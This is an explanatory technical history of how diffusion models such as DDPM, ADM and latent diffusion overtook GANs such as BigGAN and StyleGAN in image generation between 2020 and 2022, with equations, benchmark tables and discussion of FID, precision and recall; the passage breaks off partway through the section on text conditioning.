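# How diffusion models overtook GANs in image generation, 2020 to 2022

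## BigGAN and StyleGAN: image generation before diffusion

In 2020 the best image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks in which one makes images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. By the end of 2022 diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image is left, had replaced GANs in most research and in the best-known text-to-image systems. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) wrote that GANs still held the best scores on most image-generation tasks. They also listed two weaknesses, both of which stem from the way GANs learn: GANs captured less of the variety in their training data than some rival methods, and they often collapsed in training unless researchers chose the settings carefully.

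### The adversarial game

An image generator should produce new pictures that could plausibly have belonged to its training set. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed doing this by training two networks against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image x and estimates the probability that x came from the training data. In an interview with Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow compared the generator to an artist and the discriminator to an art critic who looks only at realism.

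The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images and rises when D gives them high probabilities. The second is an average over generated images and rises when D gives them low probabilities. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. Only the second term depends on G.

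In practice, D and G are trained in turns. The training program draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D's weights slightly so that it separates them better. It then runs fresh random numbers through G and the resulting images through D, calculates how each weight in G affected D's output, and adjusts those weights to raise D's estimate that the images are real. Early in training, G's images are so crude that D rejects them with near certainty. The second term then goes flat, which leaves G with almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal early on.

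The discriminator is no longer needed after training. The generator G maps random numbers z directly to pixels, so making an image takes one draw of z and one pass through G. Early diffusion models needed about a thousand network passes per image.

### Why training can fail

In theory, the game has a single best outcome, in which G reproduces the data distribution exactly and D outputs ½ for every image. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that D reaches its optimum after every change in G, but neither is true in real training.

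An ordinary image classifier trains on fixed labels, so a lower loss is progress. In a GAN, each network's loss depends on the current state of the other. When the generator improves, the distinctions the discriminator has learned no longer separate real images from generated ones, and when the discriminator catches up, it rejects images it previously accepted. A falling generator loss might therefore mean better pictures or merely a worse discriminator. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither network can do better by changing alone, and Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, pointed out that gradient descent may fail to converge to one.

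A toy problem in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) reduces GAN training to two parameters. All the real data sits at the point 0. The generator always outputs the point θ, and the discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, where a high score means "fake". Both θ and ψ should end at zero. Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The discriminator raises ψ because the generated point is positive, and a positive ψ pushes θ down towards 0. But ψ is still positive when θ reaches 0, so θ becomes negative. The discriminator then lowers ψ until it is negative too, which pushes θ back up, and the cycle repeats. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair circles the solution at a fixed distance and never reaches it.

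*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) proves that training with a more modern GAN loss also cycles instead of converging, and that a penalty on the discriminator's gradient prevents this, at least near the solution and with small enough learning rates. Practitioners came to rely on such penalties. Heusel and colleagues instead used separate learning rates for the two networks, and proved that under certain assumptions this leads to a local equilibrium. When they trained an early GAN with one shared rate, every run on celebrity faces and on bedrooms diverged. Even with two rates, they had to find workable values for each experiment.

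Goodfellow told Bauman that when he first described the idea, fellow students objected that training one network was hard enough without a second one in the inner loop. He called the objection fair and said it was a large part of why GANs no longer lead.

### Mode dropping

A GAN can also train smoothly and still fail to produce some kinds of image in its training data, a problem called mode dropping. In the extreme case, now usually called mode collapse, the generator G maps too many different values of its random input z to the same image. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario".

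The objective itself makes room for this. G learns only from D's verdicts on images that G has already made. Take a training set with ten equally common kinds of image, and a generator that makes four of them perfectly, in equal numbers, and the other six never. For any fixed generator, the ideal discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_g is the generator's own distribution. On the six missing kinds D* equals 1, but G never makes such an image, so that verdict never affects its weights. Each of the other four kinds accounts for 10% of the data and 25% of the output, which gives D* = 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29, instead of ½. So there is some pressure on G to change. It pushes away from the four overproduced kinds, though, without pointing towards the six absent ones, and it exists only if D can judge how common a kind of image ought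 to be when no single picture has a flaw. Real discriminators may not manage that. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a theoretical result by Arora and colleagues that a discriminator whose parameter count grows only polynomially with the size of the data cannot in general detect dropped modes.

### BigGAN

Two families of GAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN, led the field between 2018 and 2020. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2019) introduced BigGAN, which was built at DeepMind and trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to broccoli. The generator receives a class label along with z, and the label changes how its layers rescale their signals. This splits one very broad problem into many narrower ones. Because the user chooses the class, it is also hard for the generator to leave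 out a whole class, although the images within a class can still lack variety.

BigGAN's other changes were mostly increases in size. Brock and colleagues used batches of 2,048 images, eight times the earlier norm, and networks with two to four times as many parameters. They conjectured that larger batches help because each one covers more modes and so gives both networks a better training signal. The larger models improved faster but collapsed late in training. Constraining the discriminator strongly enough to prevent this reduced image quality too much, so the team let the collapse happen and used the weights saved before it. Their runs on the far larger JFT-300M dataset stayed stable.

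BigGAN also introduced the "truncation trick", a way to trade variety for image quality after training. During training, z is drawn from a normal distribution, so most of its values are near zero and a few are far from it. The trick redraws any value that falls beyond a chosen threshold. A low threshold keeps z close to the values that were most common in training, so individual images look better but resemble one another more. Raising the threshold brings back both the variety and the failures. The trick doesn't work with every trained network, so Brock and colleagues added a regularising penalty to the generator's weights to make it more likely to work.

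### StyleGAN and StyleGAN2

In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) redesigned the generator and kept the discriminator and loss unchanged. Older generators feed z into the first layer. StyleGAN, their system at Nvidia, first passes z through a small eight-layer network that converts it into a second list of 512 numbers, w. Each layer of the main network gets its own "style" from w, consisting of a scale and a shift for each of its feature maps. The layer normalises each map to zero mean and unit variance, then applies the scale and shift. The next layer normalises again, so each style affects only one layer.

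That turned out to give unusually fine control. The layers work their way up from a resolution of 4×4 to 1024×1024, and their styles divide the labour accordingly:

| Layers | What their styles control in a face |
|---|---|
| 4×4 to 8×8 | pose, face shape, general hairstyle, glasses |
| 16×16 to 32×32 | smaller facial features, eyes open or closed |
| 64×64 to 1024×1024 | colour scheme and fine texture |

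If a user copies the coarse styles of one face into another, the second face takes on the pose and glasses of the first but keeps its own colouring. Mapping z to w also makes images easier to edit. Because z must follow a fixed distribution, if the training data lacks some combination, such as long-haired men, the map from z to images has to be distorted to avoid that combination. w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, and its directions line up better with single attributes. Users could therefore edit an image by moving through this latent space, the space of compressed descriptions from which the generator produces images.

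Truncation also works in StyleGAN, which computes the average w over many samples and scales each new w's distance from that average by a factor ψ. At ψ = 0, every output is the same average face.

StyleGAN was well suited to faces. Karras and colleagues trained it on FFHQ, a new set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr that software had aligned and cropped so that the faces were in roughly the same position. The same generator did well on bedrooms and cars, but cats remained difficult, which its designers attributed to the variation in pose, zoom and background.

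A year later, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, addressed flaws that observers had noticed in StyleGAN's images. The most familiar was a blob like a water droplet, which they traced to the normalisation step. That step erases the relative strengths of the feature maps, and the generator apparently preserved this information by creating a strong local spike. The droplets vanished when they removed the normalisation, which StyleGAN2 replaced with a gentler rescaling of the layer's weights. They also stopped growing the network from low to high resolution during training, a practice that had left teeth and eyes stuck in place while the rest of the face turned. An added penalty smoothed the mapping from w to image, which made it much easier to recover the w for a given image.

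### FID, precision and recall

To compare systems like these, researchers needed a score. Most used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. The evaluator runs the real images and, typically, 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the activations of a late layer. Each set then has a mean vector (m for the generated images, m_w for the real ones) and a covariance matrix (C and C_w). The score treats both sets as normal distributions and measures the distance between them:

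$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. Heusel and colleagues found that FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or unrelated pictures to a set of faces. FID inherits biases from the classifier it uses, and it combines realism and variety in one number.

Precision and recall measure fidelity and diversity separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look like real data, and recall is the share of real data that the generator can reach. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version most later papers use. It uses a classifier to convert 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images into feature vectors, then draws a sphere around each real vector that reaches its third-nearest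 real neighbour. Together the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy, and precision is the fraction of generated images inside it. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated vectors.

A generator that makes realistic images of only four of the ten kinds in the data has a precision of 1.0, because everything it produces is realistic, and a recall of 0.4, because it can cover only four tenths of the data.

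Karras and colleagues report that the original StyleGAN, trained on faces, had an FID of 4.40, a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.399, while StyleGAN2 had 2.84, 0.689 and 0.492. The recall of 0.399 means that StyleGAN could not reproduce a large part of the variation in the photographs. The exact value depends on the size of the spheres used to measure recall, so it does not mean that six in ten faces belonged to a missing category. Karras and colleagues welcomed StyleGAN2's shift from precision to recall because truncation can convert recall into precision, but nothing does the reverse.

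Recall can also make a model look better than it is. In a test with handwritten digits, *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) replaced more and more of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. FID got worse as the other digits became rare, but standard recall did not change until they had disappeared.

In narrow categories, by contrast, FID can fail to detect missing variation. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that BigGAN had good FID for lemons and broccoli despite very low recall, which means it had missed much of their variation. Lemons differ little from one another, so a model can lose most of that variation without changing the mean and covariance much.

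People who judged by eye were even less likely to notice. A page of samples contains only what the generator can make, and the samples in papers were often better than the model's ordinary output. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observed that research teams reported FID for a model without truncation but almost always took their pictures from a truncated version. The original StyleGAN paper, for example, states that its sample faces use truncation at ψ = 0.7 in the low-resolution layers and that its FID scores use none.

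In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked directly for the gaps. They used a network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated scenes with one of 336 object classes, and compared the totals with those for real photographs. People, cars and fences took up too few pixels in churches generated by Progressive GAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN. Bau and colleagues then had the generator reconstruct particular photographs that contained these objects. Large human figures were missing from the reconstructions, but the rest of the scene looked fine. The researchers seem to have expected the figures to be distorted or blurred. StyleGAN did much better on bedrooms, with about the right amount of bed, curtain and cushion, but it still made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

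## DDPM and ADM: how denoising passed GANs on image quality

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues introduced the idea behind diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), a year after the first GAN. They took it from the physics of systems that gradually lose their structure. Their method repeatedly adds a little random noise to a training image until only noise is left, and a model learns to undo each step. The trained model can then start from fresh noise and work backwards to a new image.

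The steps have to be small because removing all the noise at once would mean choosing among a vast number of possible images, and no simple formula describes that choice. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the reverse of a very small step is very nearly Gaussian too, so the model only has to predict its mean and spread. This turns image generation into a long series of regression problems, with no need for a second network to evaluate the images.

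The first results were modest. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested the method on toy data, handwritten digits, textures and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. On the digits, their model scored about as well as the original GAN, with an estimated log likelihood of 317 bits against 325. They also replaced the centre of a photograph of tree bark with noise, and the model filled it in, continuing a crack that entered from the left.

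### DDPM

Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could make high-quality images. Their own model, DDPM, did so. It uses a fixed noising process with T = 1,000 steps. Step t shrinks the image slightly and adds noise with variance β_t, so that the overall scale stays constant. If α_t = 1 − β_t, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to step t, the noisy image is

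$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where x_0 is the original image and ε is standard Gaussian noise. With this formula the training program can jump straight to any noise level without simulating the steps before it.

Ho and colleagues let β rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Putting those values into the formula gives the following mixtures:

| Step | Amplitude of the image | Amplitude of the noise |
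|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 750 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

The squares of the image and noise amplitudes always add up to 1. Halfway through the noising process, the noise amplitude is more than three times the image amplitude, and by the end almost nothing of the image remains.

To train the network, the program picks a real image, a random step t and a random ε, and mixes them with the formula above. The network receives the noisy image and the number t, and tries to predict ε. Its loss is the squared error:

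$$L_{\text{simple}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction. A single network, a U-Net, handles all thousand noise levels. It shrinks the image through a stack of layers and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of equal resolution to preserve fine detail.

To generate an image, the program draws pure noise as x_1000 and repeats one update for t = 1,000 down to 1:

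$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - w_t\,n_t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad w_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here n_t is the noise that the network predicts in x_t, and w_t is the small share of it that the step removes, about 1% at step 500. Because the reverse of a random step is also random, the last term adds fresh noise z in every step except the final one. The network predicts the noise again at each step, so later steps can correct earlier ones.

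Large shapes appear first and details last. Ho and colleagues showed this with faces by stopping the denoising loop partway and continuing it several times from the same point with different random noise. Continuations from step 1,000, the start of the loop, gave very different people. Those that branched later shared attributes such as pose, hair colour and glasses. They concluded that even the image at step 750 encodes such attributes, although a viewer would see only noise.

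The choice of loss greatly affected image quality. Diffusion models can be trained using a bound on the probability they assign to the data, and this bound weights the loss at each noise level. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, which improved the FID on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). The original weights put more emphasis on removing very faint noise, and the team found that more than half of the information their model used to describe an image went to details nobody can see. Dropping the weights shifted training toward the harder and more visible parts of the task.

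### Why the loss is stationary

DDPM trains its network to predict randomly generated noise ε. This target doesn't depend on what the network has learned so far, and the distribution of training examples stays fixed, so the objective is stationary. A GAN's generator, by contrast, learns from a discriminator that changes throughout training.

An experiment by Brock and colleagues illustrates how much a GAN depends on that change. They froze the discriminator of a BigGAN shortly before the model was due to collapse and kept training the generator. The generator collapsed immediately, and the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, jumped to more than 300. The generator can exploit weaknesses in a fixed discriminator, so the discriminator has to keep learning. The DDPM loss doesn't need to adapt to the network in this way.

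The loss also discourages mode dropping, because it averages over real images. In the earlier example, a GAN's generator left out six of ten equally common kinds of image. A diffusion network that couldn't denoise those six kinds would have large errors on 60% of its training examples, and training would adjust the network to reduce those errors.

Training could still be unstable with a stationary loss. Ho and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of ten for 256×256 images because training seemed unstable at the higher rate, and some other versions of their objective were also unstable. But they kept their initial learning rate and batch size for CIFAR-10, and did most of their tuning on that dataset before applying the settings to the others.

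On CIFAR-10, DDPM's FID of 3.17 narrowly beat the 3.26 of a recent StyleGAN2 variant, when neither model used class labels. But DDPM trailed GANs on the larger 256×256 images from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by category. When Dhariwal and Nichol later recomputed the scores for bedrooms with one set of code, they got 4.89 for DDPM and 2.35 for StyleGAN. The gap was wider for cats, at 17.1 for DDPM and 7.25 for StyleGAN2. DDPM was also slow, taking 300 seconds to generate a batch of 128 images at this size on hardware comparable to eight V100 chips.

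### Improved DDPM: recall and scaling

In February 2021, OpenAI researchers Nichol and Dhariwal tested whether diffusion models cover more of the data than GANs do. Their paper, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), made two main changes to DDPM. The network also learned the variance of each reverse step, which DDPM had fixed in advance, and the schedule added noise more gradually. DDPM's schedule had destroyed small images so early that skipping up to a fifth of the denoising steps on 64×64 images did not make FID much worse.

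Nichol and Dhariwal trained diffusion models and BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN, on ImageNet at 64×64. They turned off the GAN's truncation to maximize its recall (the share of real data that a generator can cover).

| ImageNet 64×64 | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 4.06 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Improved DDPM, small | 6.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Improved DDPM, large | 2.92 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

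The small diffusion model is the fairest comparison with BigGAN-deep because each has about 100 million parameters. Its individual images were less realistic and its FID was worse, but its recall was considerably higher, meaning it covered more of the data. The large diffusion model kept nearly all of that recall and also had a better FID than BigGAN-deep.

Nichol and Dhariwal also trained models of four sizes and plotted FID against compute. On logarithmic axes the points fell roughly on a straight line, which suggests a power law. Under such a law, each doubling of compute shrinks the gap between FID and a fixed floor by about the same proportion. They called these results preliminary, and four models at one resolution are weak evidence for a law. On class-labelled ImageNet, FID eventually began to rise with longer training as the models overfitted, so they recommended stopping early and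 spending any further compute on a larger model. The pattern was still encouraging compared with BigGAN's, because Brock and colleagues had found that their widest networks helped on the huge JFT-300M dataset but not on ImageNet.

At 256×256, GANs remained ahead. The best Improved DDPM system had an FID of 12.3, against 7.0 for BigGAN-deep.

### ADM: a better network

In May 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol published "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis". They proposed two reasons why diffusion models had still trailed GANs in image quality. The first was that researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures, while diffusion architectures were new. The second was that GANs could trade diversity for fidelity, as BigGAN does with truncation, and diffusion models had no good way to do this.

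"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" first improved the architecture through ablations, experiments that change one component at a time and measure the effect. The final design is therefore called ADM, for "ablated diffusion model". The starting network had an FID of 15.33 on 128×128 ImageNet after 700,000 training iterations.

| Modification | Effect on FID |
|---|---|
| Deeper, narrower network | −0.21 |
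| Four attention heads instead of one | −0.54 |
| Attention at three resolutions instead of one | −0.72 |
| BigGAN's blocks for shrinking and enlarging the image | −1.20 |
| Rescaled shortcut connections | +0.16 |
| More heads, more attention and BigGAN's blocks together | −3.14 |

Attention layers let distant parts of an image influence one another, and several heads let a layer handle several such relationships at once. The largest gain came from a part borrowed from a GAN. Another layer works much like StyleGAN's styles, but the noise level and class label set its scales and shifts. In a separate test, the network had an FID of 13.06 with this layer and 15.08 with DDPM's simpler method. So part of the GANs' advantage had come from engineering that worked equally well without a discriminator.

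ADM's better network was enough to beat GANs on LSUN's single categories. Its FID was 1.90 on bedrooms, against StyleGAN's 2.35, and it beat StyleGAN2 on both horses (2.57 to 3.84) and cats (5.57 to 7.25). It also had higher precision and recall in all three categories. ImageNet at 256×256, with its thousand classes, was harder. ADM's FID there was 10.94, well behind BigGAN-deep's 6.95, even though both models received the class label.

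### Classifier guidance

To close that gap, Dhariwal and Nichol gave diffusion models their own way to trade diversity for fidelity, called classifier guidance. It builds on the 2015 paper, in which Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed that a diffusion model's distribution is easy to multiply by a second one, because each denoising step needs only a small adjustment. In the bark experiment, the second distribution held the known pixels in place. In ADM-G, the guided version of ADM, it is a classifier's estimate of how likely the image is to belong to the requested class.

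The classifier has to work on noisy images, so the researchers trained one on images at every noise level. At each denoising step, the program calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the log probability of the desired class y. It then shifts the mean of the step in the direction that raises this probability:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y \mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

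Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts, p_φ is the classifier, and s sets the strength of the guidance. The formula follows because each step is so small that the classifier's log probability is almost linear over the range of images the step covers. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its variance.

Setting s above 1 has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45, guidance favours the first by two to one at s = 1 and by about a thousand to one at s = 10. Strong guidance therefore concentrates samples on the most typical examples of a class. A model trained without labels needed strong guidance. At s = 1, the classifier gave its images about a 50% chance of belonging to the right class, but they didn't look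 like that class to a human viewer. At s = 10, the classifier's probability approached 100%, and FID fell from 33.0 to 12.0.

Dhariwal and Nichol also tried a simpler method, reducing the random noise in each sampling step. It produced smooth, blurry images with low precision and low recall, so it couldn't substitute for truncation.

With a model that already knew the class label, a strength of s = 1 gave the best reported balance at 256×256:

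| ImageNet 256×256 | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| ADM, unguided | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ADM-G | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

ADM lost to BigGAN-deep on this test until its designers added guidance, which more than halved its FID but lowered its recall. Its recall lead over BigGAN-deep fell by about a third, from 0.35 to 0.24. With much stronger guidance (s = 10), ADM-G had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.32, both close to BigGAN-deep's, but its FID of 9.11 was worse than the GAN's. Diffusion won with moderate guidance, which gave up some diversity but still left it with more than BigGAN-deep.

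BigGAN-deep also kept an advantage for users who cared only about realism. In tests at 128×128, guidance gave the better combination of precision and recall up to a certain level of precision, which it could not exceed. But ADM-G's samples showed its wider coverage, with close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench without a person holding it, all missing from the BigGAN-deep images shown beside them.

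### Did ADM win with equal compute?

A better score means less if it took far more computing power to reach. In an appendix, Dhariwal and Nichol claimed that their models could beat StyleGAN2 and BigGAN-deep with the same training compute or less. They measured compute in V100-days, or days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip.

ADM took less compute to train than StyleGAN2 on both horses and cats. On horses, ADM reached an FID of 2.57 in 116 V100-days, while StyleGAN2 took 130 V100-days to reach a worse FID of 3.84. On cats, ADM took 92 V100-days and StyleGAN2 took 115.

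The comparison with BigGAN-deep is rougher because Brock and colleagues reported only that they used 256 Google TPU v3 cores at this resolution and that most models took 24 to 48 hours to train. Dhariwal and Nichol counted two TPU-days as one V100-day, which gives an estimate of 128 to 256 V100-days.

| ImageNet 256×256 | V100-days | FID |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 128–256 (estimate) | 6.95 |
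| ADM-G, full training | 962 | 4.59 |
| ADM-G, stopped early | 393 | 6.49 |
| Guided 64×64 model with upsampler | 126 | 4.93 |

The model with the headline score of 4.59 took roughly four to eight times as much compute to train as BigGAN-deep. Even the version whose training was stopped early, which only just beat the GAN, took more than the highest estimate for BigGAN-deep. The equal-compute claim rests on the last row, a system of two diffusion models. The first makes a 64×64 image with guidance, and the second, the upsampler, enlarges it to 256×256. Together they took slightly less compute than the lowest estimate for BigGAN-deep and had the same precision and recall as the 962-day model.

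So the claim is true at this resolution, but for a different system from the one that scored 4.59. Guidance was still essential, because the upsampler and a longer training run without it gave an FID of 7.49, which is worse than BigGAN-deep's.

These figures cover only training. BigGAN-deep generates an image in one network pass, while ADM-G's score of 4.59 required 250 denoising passes per image, each with a classifier gradient.

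## Latent diffusion: cheaper images and text prompts

ADM produced high-quality images but needed a lot of computing time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reported that ADM took about five days to generate 50,000 images on one A100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the V100, or roughly nine seconds per image. The first diffusion models had been even slower relative to GANs. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, reported that DDPM needed around 20 hours on a gaming graphics card to generate 50,000 images of 32×32 pixels, while a GAN needed less than a minute.

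The cost of an image is the number of denoising steps times the cost of each step. Researchers reduced the number of steps first.

### Fewer sampling steps

DDPM's sampler works back through all 1,000 noise levels, but Song and colleagues noticed that nothing in the training requires this. The loss depends only on how much image and how much noise the mixture contains at each level, and not on the path from one level to the next. A sampler can therefore skip levels and still use the same trained network. Their sampler, DDIM, moves from level t to any lower level s in two stages:

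$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,n_t$$

As before, n_t is the noise that the network predicts in x_t. The first formula removes all of it at once to estimate the finished image. The second adds noise back to that estimate at the lower level s, reusing n_t where DDPM would draw fresh random noise. To make an image in 50 steps, the program jumps 20 levels at a time.

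Because the only random draw is the initial noise, the same noise always produces the same image, much as a given z does in a GAN. Song and colleagues found that 20 steps and 1,000 steps from the same noise gave images that differed mostly in minor details. They compared samplers on CIFAR-10, using one trained network throughout:

| FID on CIFAR-10, by number of steps | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
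|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM's sampler | 367.43 | 133.37 | 32.72 | 9.99 | 3.17 |
| DDIM | 13.36 | 6.84 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 4.04 |

DDPM's sampler still scored best with all 1,000 steps. It did very poorly in short runs partly because of how much noise it adds at each step. With a smaller noise variance, the random sampler had an FID of 5.78 at 100 steps, but it was still much worse than DDIM at 10 steps.

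In Improved DDPM, Nichol and Dhariwal had the network learn this variance, which matters a good deal when sampling takes a few large steps, though hardly at all over thousands of tiny ones. Their models, trained with 4,000 noise levels, came close to their best FID with only 100 sampling steps, which cut the time per image from minutes to seconds. DDIM gave better images than this method with fewer than 50 steps, but worse ones with 50 or more.

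ADM-G could use DDIM too. With 25 steps, its FID on ImageNet at 256×256 was 5.44, worse than the 4.59 it reached with 250 steps but still better than BigGAN-deep's 6.95. But each step ran a network of more than 500 million parameters over every pixel, and faster sampling didn't reduce the compute needed for training.

### Diffusion on a compressed image

Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation needed for each step. They observed that most of the information in a digital image describes details that people can't see. DDPM's simplified loss already gave those details less weight, but the network still had to process all the pixels. Their latent diffusion model (LDM), posted in December 2021 and published in 2022, splits the work between two networks.

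The first is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. After training, the autoencoder's weights stay fixed. The training program then encodes each training image, adds noise to the code, and trains a U-Net to predict that noise. The loss is the same as DDPM's, except that the U-Net receives a noisy code instead of a noisy image.

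To generate a picture, the program draws random noise with the same dimensions as a code, denoises it step by step on the small grid, and runs the decoder once at the end.

To find out how small the grid should be, Rombach and colleagues trained ImageNet models with six compression factors. A factor of 8 means the grid has one-eighth the height and width of the image. Each model had about 390 million parameters and trained for two million steps on a single A100.

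| Factor | Shape of the code | Numbers per image | Reduction | Images per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pixels) | 256×256×3 | 196,608 | none | 7 |
| 2 | 128×128×2 | 32,768 | 6× | 9 |
| 4 | 64×64×3 | 12,288 | 16× | 40 |
| 8 | 32×32×4 | 4,096 | 48× | 64 |
| 16 | 16×16×8 | 2,048 | 96× | 112 |
| 32 | 8×8×32 | 2,048 | 96× | 112 |

Models with downsampling factors of 1 and 2 learned slowly because the diffusion network still had to model most of the invisible detail. At a factor of 32, the model soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much information. One autoencoder at this factor had an FID of 31.83 just for reconstructing real photographs, compared with 1.14 for a similar one at a factor of 8. Factors of 4 and 8 gave the best combination of quality and sampling speed.

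After two million steps, the factor-8 model's FID was 38 points lower than the pixel model's. The gap is partly due to the limits of a single A100, on which the factor-8 model trained on 64 images per step and the pixel model on only 7, so the factor-8 model saw about nine times as many images. This is the comparison that matters for a group with one A100, but it doesn't mean that pixel diffusion would still be worse with more compute. With much more compute and no guidance, the two approaches had nearly the same FID on ImageNet, 10.56 for an LDM with a factor of 4 and 10.94 for ADM.

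With guidance, the same LDM had the best FID of the three systems below:

| ImageNet 256×256 | FID | Precision | Recall | Parameters | Training, V100-days | Images per second on an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 340M | 128–256 (estimate) | not reported |
| ADM-G, 250 steps | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 608M | 962 | 0.07 |
| LDM, factor 4, guided | 3.60 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 400M | 271 | 0.4 |

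The LDM matched BigGAN-deep's precision, covered far more of the data, and took less than a third of ADM-G's training compute, even counting the 29 V100-days that Rombach and colleagues list separately for the autoencoder. Its FID of 3.60 comes from a revised version of the paper, for which they retrained the model with a larger batch. Dhariwal and Nichol had already saved compute without compression. Their guided 64×64 model and upsampler took less than half as much training compute as the LDM, though their FID was worse.

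GANs still had better FIDs in some narrow categories. On bedrooms, the LDM had 2.95, StyleGAN 2.35 and a newer GAN, Projected GAN, 1.52. On FFHQ faces, the figures were 4.98, 4.16 and 3.08. The LDM had the highest precision in both categories, and no GAN had higher recall.

Latent diffusion still used adversarial training. An autoencoder trained only to minimise pixel errors produces blurry images, so Rombach and colleagues added a discriminator trained to distinguish patches of reconstructed images from patches of real ones. The decoder that produces every LDM image therefore learned its textures partly through adversarial training. Its task is easier than a GAN generator's because it always has a particular image to reproduce, and the reconstruction loss penalises it for leaving things out. Still, the team left open how far combining adversarial and diffusion training misrepresents the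 data, and acknowledged that LDMs sample more slowly than GANs because the denoising steps have to run one after another.

### Text prompts: cross-attention and classifier-free guidance

ADM took one of 1,000 class labels as input, and that label affected every part of a layer in the same way. A caption can describe several objects in different places. For text-to-image generation, Rombach and colleagues therefore used cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on different words. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, first converts the caption into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Layers throughout the U-Net then compute

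$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

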